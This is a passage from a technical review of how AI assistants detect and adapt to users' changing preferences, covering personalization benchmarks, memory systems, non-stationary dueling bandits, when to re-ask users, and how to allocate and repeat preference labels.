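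Li and colleagues have so far used their data only to set how often, and by how much, preferences change in their simulated users. Seven ratings of the same 52 preferences are also enough to estimate noise and volatility separately for each topic, and the later ratings of the event-related preferences could show whether the large changes lasted. Participants also forecast their own future ratings. Li and colleagues name stability and forecast accuracy as possible uses of the data but report no results on either.

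Researchers could use the forecasts to test for projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. Li and colleagues note that this bias would make forecasts flatter than the ratings people later give. But random error in those ratings would have the same effect. Someone whose preference stays at 5 might sensibly forecast 5 every time and then answer 4, 6 and 5. A fair test would need to remove this noise first, or check whether people underestimate changes that persist over several surveys.

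### Whether engagement measures preference

Developers can also look for changes in what people click on, without surveys. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than a million social media events, such as likes, comments, long views and skips, from 200 user histories covering 30 days. They traced 1,554 interests over time and classified 77% as reinforced (the user kept returning to the topic), 13% as diminishing, 8% as emerging and 1% as short-lived bursts.

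Jiang and colleagues looked only at sustained interests, which favours those that lasted, so the 77% figure should not be read as the share of preferences that are settled. Each of their users is also simulated from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests, which the underlying dataset combines to protect privacy. If one of the ten stops caring about running, the interest can still appear in the simulated history because of the other nine.

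A more general problem is that people can engage only with what the platform shows them. Suppose the woman sees 20 running posts in the first week and likes ten, then sees ten in the last week and likes five. She liked half the posts both times, but her interest seems to be diminishing because her likes have halved. A feed that shows more of whatever she clicked on last week can also make an interest look reinforced even if she likes a smaller share of the posts each time. Dividing engagement by the number of times a topic appeared would partly correct for this, and is possible because the logs include skips.

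Skips are hard to interpret, though, and they make up almost 64% of the events. Jiang and colleagues point out that a user may skip a post because she dislikes it, or because she is busy or scrolling quickly. They ignore isolated skips and infer a dislike only when someone skips many similar posts in a short time. This is reasonable, but even a consistent pattern of engagement doesn't show what someone would choose on reflection. To find out how closely people's engagement matches what they would choose on reflection, researchers would need to record their clicks and ask the same people about their interests during the same period.

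### Testing whether models notice a change

Real conversations rarely reveal when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues built their test from simulated users whose preferences they knew. Language models wrote six months of conversation for each of 360 users, with an average of about 4,300 turns per user. When a life event changed a user's preferences, one conversation mentioned the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes expressed them. In one history, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes replies that tell a story. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the right reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a story.

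The full benchmark has 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. About 59% concern a changed preference, and in those the old preference is one of the wrong answers. The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance were possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, so the reply that seems most natural is often wrong.

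The full benchmark provides only modest evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to update their beliefs about users. The models averaged 25.1% accuracy on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty has nothing to do with change. When they got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers. This small excess comes mainly from the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. The rate was 25.7% on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

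On easier questions, holding on to the old preference becomes the typical mistake. When Li and colleagues also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong without the history, the best score rose to 73.7%, and choosing the outdated preference accounted for 54% of errors on average.

A test like this is fair only if the life event implies the new preference. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked which of the five values described the user afterwards. At least two picked the intended value for 52 of 60 questions (87%), and all three did for 42. But all of these preferences had changed, and asking about an event's effect suggests that it had one. The check therefore shows that people can work out what a preference changed to, but not that they can tell whether it changed.

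An assistant more often needs to recognize that a preference has not changed. In the human data, most events left most of the related preferences roughly unchanged, whereas a majority of the benchmark's questions involve a change. Training an assistant to do well on this mix of questions might make it drop old preferences too readily. For example, a woman who tore a ligament may still want detailed plans, but for rehabilitation instead of racing. Scoring changed and unchanged preferences separately, then weighting the two scores by how often real preferences change, would better measure how useful an assistant is.

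### What one added sentence reveals

Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on a subset of 200 questions. All of these concerned changed preferences, so the results are not comparable with the 52.8% on the full benchmark. The models answered the same questions with three different inputs:

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
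|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The second input cut the typical history from about 117,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to 5,300, but neither model scored higher, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues then added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and what it is now. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, which suggests that both models often failed to infer the new preference even when the input contained the relevant facts.

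The explanation fits GPT-6 Astra better. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox, put in the same place, left its score almost unchanged, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it added 17 points. With Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence added 4.6 points and the paraphrase only 6.7, so learning about the change may have had little to do with much of its improvement. GPT-6 Astra did worst on the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence. It got 20% of them right, no better than guessing, and 47% when the sentence stated the change.

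Failing to infer the change can't be the whole problem, though, because GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after being told outright. About half of both models' remaining errors were choices of the outdated preference. The models may have had trouble matching replies to preferences. When they read single replies without any history, they named the intended preference about 82% of the time. They may also give too much weight to earlier conversations in which the user showed the old preference, even after she says it no longer applies. Better inference from life events would solve neither problem, so a developer would need to know which is more common.

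### Why searching the history fails

An assistant can't always reread months of conversation, so many systems search it for passages that resemble the current request. Li and colleagues tested this on the 2,484 questions about changed preferences by giving five models ten turns chosen by shared words, similarity of meaning or recency. Every method lowered every model's score, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost between 9 and 12 points.

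Searching by shared words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A request for a training plan shares words like "run" and "week" with earlier requests for plans, but none with "I've torn a ligament". The search therefore tends to return the old preference and miss the reason to doubt it.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem with expired interests, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 51.4% of cases when it used Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short facts and retrieves those most similar to a request. It did so in 25.7% of cases when it kept a written profile of the user and revised it as new activity came in. Mem0 can retrieve a fact that is on topic but out of date, whereas revising a profile gives the model a chance to remove outdated facts.

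Summaries don't help if the model writing them misses the change in preference. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to take notes on the relevant conversations in the 200-question subset, recording any preference that had changed and why. When answering from these notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%, both lower than when they read the conversations themselves.

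Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, replace similarity with a measure of how useful each past turn is:

usefulness = log(chance of the right answer with this turn / chance without it)

If a turn mentioning the ligament raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 60%, its usefulness is log(3), or about 1.1, even if it shares no words with the request. A turn that leaves the chance unchanged scores zero. Calculating this score requires the right answer, which an assistant doesn't have, so Qin and colleagues trained a model on questions with known answers to predict which turns would be useful. With one of the two models they tested, this method averaged 84.9% on four memory benchmarks, compared with 65.6% for the best alternative.

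Some of that gain may come from training on other questions from the same benchmarks. The method also shares the weakness that the added sentence exposed. A small language model calculates the probabilities, and if its predictions don't reflect how a torn ligament affects a training plan, a mention of the injury will score near zero.

### Keeping a record of the change

Once an assistant has noticed a change, it has to decide what to store. Replacing the old preference saves space but loses information that may matter later. If the assistant records that the woman switched to gentle plans because of an injury, and not just that she likes them, it has a reason to reconsider when she mentions that she has recovered.

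*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system that keeps this history. Whenever new information revises an existing memory, the system saves the old and new versions, the reason for the change and the supporting evidence, and never deletes these records. For each question, the assistant gets the relevant current memories and any relevant records of change. In one simulated example, a user likes intense hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and later enjoys light walks.

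On 505 questions about such users, adding the history raised average accuracy across eight models from 47.3% to 49.0%, and seven of the eight improved. The models answered every question correctly in 43.2% of chains of related questions, up from 40.0%, though a chain contained only 1.6 questions on average. Accuracy rose by about five points on questions about how a preference had developed. A record of conflicting preferences doesn't settle which one should apply, and accuracy fell by about one point on questions where the assistant had to decide between them.

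*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores similar records, with the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. It first finds facts related to a request and then follows links from those facts to records of change. The request therefore doesn't have to resemble the event, as long as the system has already connected the event to the preference. The paper compares this system with other ways of searching or storing the history on PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark of simulated users:

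| Model and length of history | Best alternative | With linked records of change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 53.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 32,000 tokens | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens | 46.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 128,000 tokens | 61.6% | 64.7% |

Removing the records of change and keeping only the facts lowered accuracy in all four settings, so the records help. But the improvement was not largest on questions about how a preference had changed, where the larger model scored 62% with the shorter histories and Mem0 scored 65%. The system did better at applying preferences to new situations, where it scored highest in all four settings.

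Both systems depend on a language model to detect the change, and in both tests later conversations usually reveal the new preference, at least indirectly. The results are therefore little evidence of how the systems would perform when a life event is the only clue. The system in *TRANSMEM* also checks for a change only after it has collected several possible signs of one, so that a stray remark doesn't overwrite a preference. That makes sense when answers are noisy, but it can delay the response to a single important remark. And if a message doesn't resemble any existing topic, the system starts a new one instead of treating the message as a possible change. For example, it could file the woman's torn ligament under injuries, where nothing would prompt it to compare the injury with her taste in training plans.

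## Deciding when to ask again

An assistant that suspects a person's preference has changed can ask her about it, or show her an alternative answer and see which one she picks. Both take up her time, and the alternative may be worse than the answer she would otherwise have received. Researchers study this trade-off as a bandit problem. In each round, a system chooses one of several options whose value it doesn't know and learns only how good that option was. The assistive bandit described earlier adds a human partner to this problem. A system's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option in every round.

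In a dueling bandit, the system shows two options and learns only which one the person prefers. The usual regret for one round is:

regret = average, over the two options shown, of (chance that the best option beats it − 50%)

Suppose the system shows the best option next to one that it beats 80% of the time. The regret is (0 + 0.3)/2, or 0.15.

If preferences change, the best option changes too. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives the example of two options that swap places halfway through. Say the woman from the running example always prefers long answers for 5,000 rounds and short ones for the next 5,000. A system that shows only long answers has no regret compared with any single fixed choice, since long and short are each right half the time. Dynamic regret compares the system's choice in each round with the best option in that round, and here it totals 2,500.

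### Why a rejected option needs another try

The system will detect when the woman tires of long answers, because it keeps showing them to her. But if she comes to like short answers, which it stopped showing months ago, it may never detect the change, because her choices among the remaining options may not reflect it.

Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that no system can avoid this problem. Their proof divides the rounds into stretches. If a system tries a rejected option only n times in T rounds, there must be a stretch of roughly T/n rounds in which it hardly tries that option, and the option could become the best one during that stretch.

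Good methods for unchanging preferences try a bad option only about log(T) times in T rounds, or about 9 times in 10,000. They could therefore miss a change for about 1,100 rounds. Trying the option 100 times would cut this delay to about 100 rounds, but would waste 100 rounds if nothing changed. Trying it about √T times, as here, is roughly the best compromise, which is why regret must grow at least as fast as √T when preferences can change.

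### Upper-confidence methods that forget

An upper-confidence method gives each option the benefit of the doubt. It adds a bonus to the option's average reward, and the bonus is larger for options with less evidence. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common version is:

score = average reward + √(log(t) / (2 × number of times shown))

Here t is the current round. The system shows the option with the highest score. In the ordinary version, evidence never expires, so the system very rarely retries an option with a long bad record. Garivier and Moulines analyse two ways to make evidence expire.

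The sliding-window method works as follows:

1. Keep only the results of the last τ rounds.
2. Calculate each option's average reward in that window.
3. Add the bonus, with log(τ) in place of log(t) once the window is full, and counting only showings inside the window.
4. Show the option with the highest score, and show any option that has dropped out of the window altogether.

If the woman liked 70% of 90 long answers and 50% of 10 short ones in a window of 100 rounds, the bonuses are 0.16 and 0.48. The scores are then 0.86 and 0.98, so the system shows a short answer. If her tastes stay the same, the two scores are equal when about 17 of every 100 answers are short. With a window of 1,000 rounds, that falls to about 5 in every 100, but an old preference affects the scores for longer.

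The discounted method replaces the window with the exponential discount γ described earlier. An option's count is the discounted number of times the system has shown it, so the count shrinks whenever the system shows something else. The bonus is also twice as large as in the window method. With γ at 0.99, a short answer with a count of 10 has a bonus of 0.96. If the system doesn't show it for 50 rounds, its count falls to 6 and its bonus rises to 1.23. The system therefore returns to neglected options without needing a separate rule.

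Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of 2√(T × log(T) / number of changes). This gives about 270 rounds for 5 changes in 10,000 rounds, and 86 for 50 changes. The developer has to know the number of changes in advance, which is the main practical weakness of both methods.

In one of their simulations, the best option paid out 50% of the time. A third option, which had paid out 40%, rose to 90% in round 3,000 and fell back to 40% in round 5,000. The ordinary method detected the rise quickly because it had little evidence on the third option. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best option. If it had shown the third option in all 2,000 good rounds, it would need about 8,000 more rounds at 40% to bring that option's average down to 50%, ignoring the bonuses. The two forgetting methods adapted much faster. So a large store of old evidence can delay the discovery that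 a favourite has got worse, even though the system shows it constantly.

### Testing for change with comparisons

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, look for changes directly. Their DETECT method alternates between learning and testing:

1. Run an ordinary dueling method for a fixed number of rounds and take its best guess at the favourite.
2. Show the favourite next to each of the other options in turn.
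3. For each pair, keep the last w results and compare the favourite's wins in the first half with its wins in the second half.
4. If the difference for any pair exceeds a threshold, discard everything and start again.

The method is designed for "weak regret", which counts only the better of the two options shown. Testing then adds no regret as long as the favourite is the best option, because the person can always pick it. This suits a chatbot that shows two answers side by side, although the user still has to read both.

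The settings that come with the mathematical guarantee require a lot of data. To catch a change from 80% to 20% within 10,000 rounds, w has to be 820. With ten options there are nine pairs to test, so filling the windows takes 7,380 comparisons. The change-point tests described earlier needed fewer than ten answers for a change of this size, but the developer had to know the chances before and after it and accept an occasional false alarm. Kolpaczki and colleagues ran many of their simulations for a million rounds, more than any annotator could complete.

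They also propose a simpler method, Beat the Winner Reset. The current favourite plays a match against one challenger at a time, and the first to reach a set number of wins becomes or remains the favourite. The loser joins the back of the queue, so every option eventually gets another chance. Matches get longer as the favourite keeps winning and return to their original length when it loses. If the best option beats every other at least 80% of the time, the first match is to 7 wins and the tenth in a row with the same favourite is to 19. The developer doesn't need to know how often preferences change, but the method's guarantee requires them to know how clearly the best option wins.

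### The best that any system can do

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, work out how fast regret must grow. Their method keeps a weight for each option, raises it when the option wins, and after every round gives each option a small share of the total weight. A long-rejected option can therefore recover quickly. With K options, T rounds and S switches in preferences, its dynamic regret is of the order:

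√(S × K × T)

They prove that no method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithms. The figures below are for 10 options and 10,000 rounds, before constants and logarithms:

| Switches | Regret if S is known in advance | Regret if S is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 700 | About 1,600 |
| 50 | About 2,200 | About 15,800 |

If the developer knows how many switches to expect, ten times as many cause only about three times as much regret. Otherwise, the bound on regret grows in proportion to S. Regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 5,000, so the last figure in the table provides no useful guarantee.

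For gradual change, Saha and Gupta use the total variation, V. This adds up, over all rounds, the largest change in any pair's choice probability. A slide from 80% to 20% contributes 0.6 if it moves steadily in one direction, however long it takes. The regret is then of the order:

V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With the same 10 options and 10,000 rounds, a V of 1 gives 1,000 and a V of 8 gives 2,000. The developer also has to know V.

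These formulas describe long runs. For a person who answers 500 comparisons and changes her mind five times, the first formula gives a regret of about 160, while the largest possible is 250, so it is little use to the developer for such a short record. As with NS-DPO, more data won't help if preferences keep changing at a steady rate, because S then grows along with T.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

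Counting every switch in preference makes the problem look harder than it is. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example in which option 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while options 2 and 3 swap places every round. Option 1 is always the right choice. A developer who only wants to give the woman the best answer doesn't need to know how she currently ranks the other two.

The ANACONDA method has a guarantee that depends only on how often the best option changes, and it can be used without knowing that number. It drops options that lose too much, and starts again from scratch when every option has done so. Because an option it has just dropped could soon become the best, it also occasionally brings all the dropped options back for a trial of random length. Short trials are more likely than long ones. In round 100 after a restart, the chance of starting a 4-round trial is 5%, and the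 chance of starting a 64-round trial is about 1%.

Some changes in the best option don't matter much either, because they are small or quickly reversed. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count only "significant shifts". An option has significant regret over a period if:

sum of (chance that the best option beats it − 50%) ≥ √(K × number of rounds)

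A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some period since the last shift, so that no safe choice is left. With ten options, one that loses to the best option 80% of the time accumulates significant regret in about 111 rounds, while one that loses 60% of the time takes 1,000 rounds.

Suk and Agarwal show that no method can reliably track these shifts for every kind of preference. Their counterexample has three options, such as long, medium and short answers. On rested days, the woman always picks long over short but barely notices the difference between medium and either of them. On tired days, her preferences are reversed. If a coin toss decides which kind of day it is in each round, either answer in any pair is equally likely to win. Medium is always nearly as good as the best answer, but the system can't learn this because the results would be the same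 if long or short were the safe choice. In the worst case, the regret over T rounds is at least T/8, or 1,250 in 10,000 rounds, even though no significant shift occurs. Recording whether she was tired would make this particular problem easy.

Tracking is possible if preferences meet two conditions in every round. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, their margin for A over C must be at least as large as each of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. The three-option example breaks the second condition because one margin is huge while the other two are tiny. When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's method achieves a regret of about √(K × T × number of significant shifts) without knowing how often shifts occur. Bradley–Terry preferences meet both conditions. Whether a developer can use this result therefore depends on how well the Bradley–Terry formula describes the person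 at each moment, and mood swings that the formula leaves out can make it less accurate.

### When showing an option changes the preference

All of these methods assume that a person's preferences change independently of what the system does. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, used comics to test a related assumption, that preferences are fixed. Two groups of about 40 people read the same 50 comics from five series and rated each one from 1 to 9. One group read the series in rotation, and the other read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If preferences were fixed, the order shouldn't affect the ratings. But the groups' average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points, and their ratings for two other series also differed significantly, all within half an hour.

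People who read comics less than daily gave ratings 0.6 to 1.5 points higher when the series rotated, while daily readers gave ratings 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when the series came in blocks. The result for daily readers is less certain because each group had only 16 or 17 of them, and a few generous raters could have raised the averages for all five series. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, since they treat one person's ten ratings of a series as independent. In the block order, each series came at a particular point in the session, so boredom with the whole task could explain part of the difference.

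Researchers have built several kinds of bandit in which rewards depend on past exposure. Liu and colleagues describe some in which the reward rises or falls with the number of times the system has shown an option, others in which it depends on the time since the last showing, and a third kind in which it follows hidden dynamics that the system has to learn.

When enjoyment depends on what a person was shown recently, the best plan may be a schedule. Suppose a user's enjoyment of a long answer is 0.8 if the previous answer was short but 0.5 if it was also long, and their enjoyment of a short answer is always 0.6. Showing only long answers gives 0.5 per round after the first, showing only short ones gives 0.6, and alternating gives an average of 0.7. A system that ignores exposure might show long answers until their average falls, switch to short ones, then try a long one again and find that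 the user seems to like it. The preference would look volatile to a developer reading these ratings, although the rule behind them never changes. Asking again after breaks of different lengths would help reveal that rule.

Exposure also makes learning harder. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study a dueling problem in which the pair shown to a person affects her next state. The comparisons that reveal her preference may also lead to a worse state for the rest of the session. For long runs with H comparisons per session, this raises the unavoidable regret by a factor of H^(1/3), which is a doubling when sessions have eight comparisons. Regret here compares the system with the best fixed rule for all sessions, so low regret doesn't mean that the system keeps up with change.

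Dynamic regret has a different weakness. It counts whatever the person prefers at the moment as correct, even if the system caused that preference. Under the earlier mere-exposure equation, a system that shows only long answers will eventually make her prefer them, and its regret will then fall to zero.

### Bandits for chatbot feedback

Developers have begun to apply dueling bandits to language models, but they mostly assume that people's tastes stay the same. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which comparisons are worth paying annotators for. Its guarantee assumes a single, unchanging reward function, and its experiments use synthetic preferences.

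*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests a system that chooses between six styles of tutoring. Each student asked 24 questions and picked one of two answers to each. The system started from what it had learned about earlier students and then adapted to the new one. On new topics and students, it removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret that comes from showing random pairs. The students were role-playing language models whose preferences stayed fixed for the whole session.

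*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests a system that chooses which language model should answer each user. In each round, the system shows the user an answer from the model it currently rates best for them and an answer from another model picked at random. With 200 simulated users, 10 comparisons closed 29% of the gap between serving the average taste and knowing each user's own taste, and 40 comparisons closed 58%. Because the second model is picked at random, no model is permanently ruled out, which would also be useful if tastes changed. But the simulated users had fixed tastes. If a real user's tastes changed completely after every 40 comparisons, the system would spend most of its time well below 58%.

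Methods that allow for changing preferences need even more data. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) notes that an earlier system for detecting these changes needed so much data that users had a worse experience at first.

### The cost of a question

Regret does not include the annoyance of answering questions, and the evidence on how much people mind them is indirect. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between replies that used different strategies:

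| Strategy | Clear preference | Uncertain preference | Revised preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the stated preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators rarely wanted a question when the preference was clear, but most wanted a question or a choice of options when it was unclear. They judged single replies in simulated conversations, so the results don't measure how irritation builds up when an assistant keeps asking.

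Dey and colleagues found that eight language models asked too little. When the preference was uncertain, 59% of the models' replies mainly acted on the old one. The models picked a suitable reply in 82% of multiple-choice questions, but only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves used a suitable strategy. When told which strategy to use, they followed it 95% of the time. Their difficulty was therefore in deciding to ask, and a separate rule could make that decision.

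A simple rule balances the cost of asking against the cost of missing a change. Suppose that one question settles the matter, and that an outdated preference spoils every answer until the next question. If the system asks every m answers, it will notice a change after about m/2 answers on average. The best interval is then:

m = √(2 × cost of a question / chance of a change per answer)

If a question is as annoying as one spoiled answer and preferences change once in 200 answers, the system should ask every 20 answers. If they change once in 20,000 answers, it should ask every 200. A preference that is 100 times as stable therefore needs a tenth as many questions. If replies are so noisy that each check takes five questions, the interval between checks for the less stable preference rises from 20 answers to about 45. Offering the favourite beside an alternative may be less annoying than a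 direct question, which would shorten the interval.

The assistant should ask sooner when something hints that a preference has changed. In the HorizonBench surveys, about 8% of the preferences that people thought an event might affect moved by three points or more. If that is the chance that the woman's torn ligament has changed her taste in training plans, and the next planned question is 20 answers away, waiting would spoil 1.6 answers on average (0.08 × 20). That is worse than asking her one extra question, so the assistant should ask now.

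## Dividing and weighting feedback between stable and volatile regions

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so each extra comparison about training plans leaves one fewer for everything else. The developer has to decide which region the next label should come from and also how much each label should count in training. One measure of stability can't settle both, because noisy answers in a region are a reason to collect more labels there but also to trust each one less.

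### Collecting labels where answers vary most

Survey researchers have a standard way to divide a fixed number of questions among groups, called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It makes the estimate of the overall average as precise as possible:

labels for a region ∝ size of the region × standard deviation of its answers

For a choice between A and B, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the chance of picking A. Suppose the woman from the running example picks A 95% of the time in one region, 80% in a second and 50% in a third, and the regions are equally large. The standard deviations are 0.22, 0.40 and 0.50, so splitting 100 labels in proportion to them gives the regions about 19, 36 and 45.

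The standard error of the overall average falls only slightly, from 3.9 percentage points with an equal split to 3.7, and the developer could get the same reduction by collecting ten more labels. A bigger problem is that an assistant has to choose an answer in each region and rarely needs her average choice across them. In the third region she prefers each answer equally often, so the 45 labels there give a precise estimate that doesn't affect which answer the assistant should give.

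### Collecting labels that could change a decision

The alternative is to ask what the assistant would do differently after seeing the label. This is the value of information:

value of a label = expected result of the best decision after seeing it − expected result of the best decision now

Suppose the assistant must choose between long and short answers in some region, and the developer initially considers every value of p equally likely. The result is the chance that the woman prefers the answer she gets.

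| Long and short choices so far | Value of the next label |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 percentage points |
| 10 and 10 | 2.2 points |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 points |
| 19 and 1 | 0 |

Neyman allocation treats the first three rows alike because the estimated standard deviation is 0.5 in all of them, but the value of information falls as evidence for a toss-up accumulates. The developer should also multiply that value by how often the decision comes up. A gain of half a percentage point over 10,000 future answers means about 50 better answers, while a gain of ten points over 20 answers means two.

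Valuing labels one at a time can understate their value, though. If the woman has picked the long answer three times and the short one once, no single answer can change the decision, so the next label seems worthless. But there is a 7% chance that she would pick the short answer three times in a row, and the assistant would then do better by 11 points if it switched to short answers. Three labels together are therefore worth about 0.8 points. The zero in the last row of the table also holds only if her preference doesn't change. If it might, the assistant needs to check occasionally, even with a record of 19 to 1.

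### Repeating an old comparison or asking a new one

After choosing a region, the developer can repeat a comparison the woman has already answered or ask her a new one. Most research on this choice concerns labels that can be right or wrong, such as whether a photograph shows a shop. If each label is right 70% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 78% of the time. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested whether that improvement is worth the extra labels by adding simulated errors to 12 datasets and training decision trees on them. On a mushroom dataset, repeating labels worked better than labelling new examples when there were 100 examples and labels were 60% accurate, but worse when there were 50 examples and labels were 80% accurate.

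Repeated labels are also more worthwhile when examples are expensive to prepare. When preparing an example cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were 60% accurate, the majority of five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets for the same money and tied on the other. Chatbot answers are cheap to generate, so this argument for repeated labels is weaker in preference data.

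Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, studied why repeated labels help only in some cases. In simulations with 500 labels that were 75% accurate, repeated labels helped flexible models such as decision trees, which can memorise individual errors. Simple models such as logistic regression did better with new examples. New examples also worked better with large budgets. For decision trees, single labels overtook repeated ones at a budget of about 4,000 labels when accuracy was 55%, and at about 60,000 when it was 75%.

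These findings give no clear answer for reward models, which are very flexible but usually train on large datasets. A model of one person is less flexible, with perhaps a dozen weights, but has few labels to train on. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling examples can be worthwhile even when there are far more unlabelled examples than the developer has the budget to label. Its method chooses which examples to relabel, and relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

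Sheng and colleagues give the example of an item with 600 positive labels and 400 negative ones, where each label is 60% accurate. The true answer is almost certainly positive, so more labels would add little. If a woman picks the long answer in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, more comparisons would also add little, but she has a 60% preference, which a majority vote would turn into a 100% preference. Repeated comparisons should therefore measure how strong a preference is, and the developer should keep the minority answers.

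The choice of which comparisons to repeat also matters. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the items with the most evenly divided labels, the method kept selecting the same small set. It never relabeled items whose few labels agreed but were wrong, and in the long run it did worse than relabeling the items in turn. If each label is 60% accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand, three identical labels are right only 77% of the time.

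A better method combined uncertainty about the majority label, given the number of labels, with the model's uncertainty about its own prediction. Averaged over the learning process and all 12 datasets, it reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for taking turns. Using the model's uncertainty alone averaged 78.8%, but did worse than taking turns on two datasets. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) likewise reports that traditional methods for choosing new examples perform poorly when relabelling is an option.

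None of this allows for noise that differs between regions. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, do so for computer simulations that give a different result each time they run. They aim for accurate predictions everywhere, and their rule compares the best available repeat with every possible new question. In simplified form:

gain from a new question = reach / (uncertainty + noise)

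Reach measures how much an answer to that question would reveal about all the others. Uncertainty is how little the model knows about the question, and noise is the variance of a single answer to it. Suppose a new question has a reach of 2 and an uncertainty of 1, and the best repeat has a gain of 0.5. If the noise variance is 1, the new question's gain is 1, so the developer should ask it. If the noise variance is 4, its gain is 0.4, so the repeat is better. The two gains are equal at a noise variance of 3.

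The noise that matters here is in the new questions. If they are all noisy enough, the best choice may be to repeat a question from a quieter region. Binois and colleagues also look several steps ahead, because asking a new question now creates one that they can repeat later. In one of their examples, the best plan was three repeats followed by a new question.

The rule assumes that the quantity being estimated does not change. Where preferences drift, repeating a question also tests whether the old answer still holds, and the formula does not include that benefit.

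### When adaptive questioning fails

Active learning methods use a person's answers so far to choose the next question. They usually need fewer answers than random questioning does, but they rely on the earlier answers being a good guide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when they are not. It simulates 50 people per setting, each making up to 50 comparisons between two options by adding up weighted features.

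One active method chose the comparison closest to a toss-up. A second, Bayesian active method chose the comparison that would reveal the most about the person's weights, using the same idea as the measure of model disagreement for ensembles. A third method chose comparisons at random. In one set of tests, each person's preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some people began to consider only one feature, others began to consider more features, and others adopted entirely new weights.

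With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well after preferences changed. When people narrowed their attention to their most important feature after 10 comparisons, it outperformed random questions again within another 10. After a complete change of weights, it took up to 20. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' dependence on earlier answers.

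All three methods learned from old and new answers equally, so discounting the old ones might have helped. But this was also true when questions were chosen at random, which suggests that the choice of questions was part of the problem. A method that has learned that someone cares only about waiting time will ask fine-grained questions about waiting time, and the answers provide little information about what that person cares about after their preferences change.

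The active methods also lost their advantage when the model was wrong. The simulated people sometimes used if-then rules, combinations of features, or information the model didn't have. The further their reasoning was from a weighted sum, the less the choice of questions helped. With if-then rules and few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

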